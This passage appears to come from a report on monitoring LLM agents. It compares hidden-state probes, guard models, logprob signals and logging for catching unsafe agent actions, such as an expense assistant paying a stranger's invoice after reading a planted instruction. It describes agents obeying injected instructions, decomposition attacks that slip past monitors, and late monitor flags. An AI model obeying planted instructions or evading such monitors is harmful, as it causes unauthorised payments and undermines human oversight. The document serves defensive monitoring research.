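Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety From Within*, provide the most direct evidence for a reader model. They ran complete agent transcripts from six benchmarks through an unmodified Qwen3-4B and trained a linear probe on a middle layer. They compared the probe with released guard models, which are small language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. They also tested a version of the probe that combines several layers. The table gives the average macro-F1 out of 100.

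| Monitor | Test runs from all six benchmarks | Each benchmark left out of training in turn |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG-4B, the best released guard | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| Linear probe on Qwen3-4B | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| Multi-layer probe on Qwen3-4B | 86.2 | 65.7 |

The reader's advantage over the best guard was large when the reader had trained on runs from the same benchmark, and small otherwise. On a benchmark with runs by GPT-4o, o3-mini and three other agents, the linear probe scored 67.9 and the best guard 43.3. With that benchmark left out of training, the scores were 56.2 and 49.3. On AgentDojo, where a run is unsafe if the agent obeyed a planted instruction, the multi-layer probe scored 76.9 and the best guard 62.5. With AgentDojo left out, the scores were 56.2 and 54.8, a difference within the margin of error.

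Most of the probes' large advantage comes from training on labelled transcripts. When Jiao and Anderson fine-tuned all of Qwen3-4B on the same transcripts, it scored about 84, between the two probes' scores. A company could therefore get similar accuracy from a text monitor trained on the same runs, but the probe takes less work to train and run. Training took 0.36 hours, compared with 2.11 for fine-tuning, and each verdict took 40 milliseconds. At that speed, one processor could check all 200,000 daily steps in a little over two hours.

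Another of their experiments suggests that a model reading a transcript can encode information that its verdict doesn't reflect. They used pairs of transcripts with identical messages and actions, but in one of each pair, the description of the tool the agent called was missing some information. The guards' verdicts did not distinguish the risky transcript from the safe one. In ordinary open models, a direction in the hidden states ranked up to 98% of the pairs correctly. For this particular fault, though, a program that compares each tool description with a stored copy would work just as well.

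None of this proves that a reader beats a frontier model at reading transcripts. Jiao and Anderson compared their probe with guards of 4 to 8 billion parameters, and scored finished runs instead of steps awaiting approval. The replay experiment by Oldfield and colleagues gives only indirect support, because it did not use a separate reader model. The expense company should therefore compare the reader, on its own runs, with the best available language model and with a text classifier trained on the same labels.

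Switching to an open-weight agent to gain access to its internals is a bigger decision, because the new agent will make different mistakes. Suppose the closed agent sends 10 unauthorised payments in a month and the text monitor stops 80% of them, so two get through. If an open agent sends 30 and its probe stops 90%, three get through, and the company would be less safe despite having a better monitor. Running both agents on the same tasks and counting the harm that remains after monitoring would be a better test than comparing the monitors alone.

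### A service that returns a few logprobs

A company that gets log-probabilities for only two or three alternatives per token can still compute the surprisal and margin where the agent names a tool or fills in an argument, and can bound the entropy. It should save these values from the first day, because it can't recover them later by replaying a closed model's transcript, and a few weeks of records are enough to find out whether they predict anything.

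Ordinary errors, such as a wrong cost centre, are the most promising target because Wilhelm and Kao found entropy useful for predicting bad actions. Planted instructions are less promising, given the mixed results of Oldfield and colleagues. They also warn that the logprob margin's success on one-token answers may not carry over to behaviour over a long task.

A logprob monitor has to beat both the text monitor and a rule that uses only run length and step number, since longer runs fail more often. The company loses little if the logprob monitor adds nothing. If it helps, the text monitor should still be able to work alone in case the provider withdraws logprobs. A reader model is the next thing to try, and it has to beat the same two baselines. Switching to a weaker agent only to obtain logprobs would be hard to justify, given the mixed evidence for them.

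### Open weights without an autoencoder

A company that hosts its agent can compute exact entropy and train a probe on hidden states or on the model's own neurons. A probe is fast and cheap to run, so it suits a company that checks so many steps that using a language model to check them would be too slow or expensive. It also suits a company whose agent must act within a fraction of a second.

The labels need the most care, because the probe in *The Agent Knew* at first missed planted instructions. For the stranger's invoice, the training set should include payments that employees requested, payments that a planted instruction caused, and runs in which the agent read such an instruction and ignored it.

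The baselines for the probe are a text classifier trained on the same labels and a language model that also reads the agent's reasoning, which this company can supply. If the probe matches them, it can serve as the first layer of a cascade and save money. If it catches attacks that both miss, it should be able to raise an alarm on its own. Better accuracy is a weak reason to move on to sparse features, because dense probes did as well or better in most comparisons. The company would need another reason, such as an auditor who has to know what a warning is based on. Even then, it should compare the cost of training an autoencoder with the cost of switching to a model that already has a public one.

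### Open weights with a public autoencoder

When a public autoencoder exists for the model and layer, trying sparse features takes days instead of months. The company should first run its own transcripts through the autoencoder and check how much of each hidden state the features reconstruct, particularly around tool calls and error messages. It can then train a sparse probe and compare it with a dense probe on the same tokens.

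If the dense probe is more accurate, it should set off the alarms. The features may still help reviewers, and the company can measure this by attaching feature labels to a random half of the alarms and timing the decisions. At the rates in the budget above, cutting one minute from the review of each of 560 alarms would save $560 a day. But reviewers who trust a misleading label could become quicker and less accurate, so the trial should include some alarms whose correct answer is known.

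The main drawback is that the next model will need its own autoencoder. Keeping an older agent until that autoencoder exists makes sense only if the explanations are strictly required. Otherwise the company can upgrade, retrain the dense probe, and do without feature labels for a while.

### The model's provider

A provider has access to every signal and enough traffic to justify the engineering. It can run a probe on all traffic and send a small share of it to a language model, as Google and Anthropic do for chat. It can also train the agent's own model to answer a question about the run, as Oldfield and colleagues did. The question adds only a few tokens, so this should take much less computation than having a second model read the whole transcript.

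Since the provider can afford strong text monitors, it should test its probes against a fine-tuned language model that sees the full reasoning and system prompt. It should also track planted attacks through every filter to the reviewer, including attacks by people who know about the monitor. It should separately test when the monitors raise their first flag. Pramod and colleagues studied users who split a harmful project into innocent-looking requests. With a false-alarm limit of 10%, their better monitors flagged over 90% of these runs, but even the best monitor first flagged the project between the agent's first harmful step and the project's completion in only half of the runs. Most of the other first flags came before the agent had done anything harmful, and an automatic stop at that point would also interrupt many legitimate projects.

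Sparse features are easier to justify for the model provider than for the other deployers, because one autoencoder can serve many investigations and the provider knows when the next model is coming. Unlike its customers, however, the provider doesn't know who may approve what. A probe at OpenAI or Anthropic can't show whether a payee is one of the expense company's suppliers unless the transcript contains that information.

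### Demanding access or improving the logs

Some researchers think deployers should not have to accept the limits of the closed services. According to Oldfield and colleagues, monitors that read an agent's reasoning work reasonably well on current models, but later models may reason less transparently or without writing any text. A customer who can read only the transcript would then lose its best signal. Jiao and Anderson conclude that internal representations are already a practical basis for detecting harm in agents' runs. Another argument for more access is that the expense company is responsible for the payments its assistant makes, yet must rely on the provider's account of anything that happens inside the model. Charnock and colleagues argue for wider access for outside evaluators, who would face the same problem.

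Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* that failures and attacks are a normal part of running applications built on language models, however good the model becomes. They think deployers most need the kind of monitoring and incident response that security teams already use for company computers. They want the application to log raw prompts and, for each retrieved document, its identity, its source and a fingerprint of its text that would reveal tampering. They also want it to check each tool result against the expected format and raise a warning if something that should be data contains an instruction.

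For the stranger's invoice, such a log would show that the account number first appeared in an email from outside the company, which is the fact a reviewer needs. A hidden state might reflect this too, but reading it would require a probe trained for the purpose. David C's advice to take away privileged tools goes further, because it does not depend on anyone detecting the attack. Zhang and colleagues also list exposed logits among the ways an application can leak data its model has memorised, so the access one side demands is a security risk to the other. Their position paper argues for these records but does not test how many attacks they would stop.

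A company that has to choose this year should start with logs and limits on tools. It needs good logs to label runs for any kind of probe, and the measured advantage of internals over a well-trained text monitor is mostly small. The case for arranging access to internals early is stronger for future models, because a customer that waits until their reasoning becomes unreadable will have no labelled runs and no agreement with its provider. As a possible compromise, the provider could train a probe on the customer's labelled runs and return only its score with each tool call. The customer would get a signal fitted to its own rules, and the provider would not have to release hidden states. The customer could then test that score against its text monitor, as it would any other tier.
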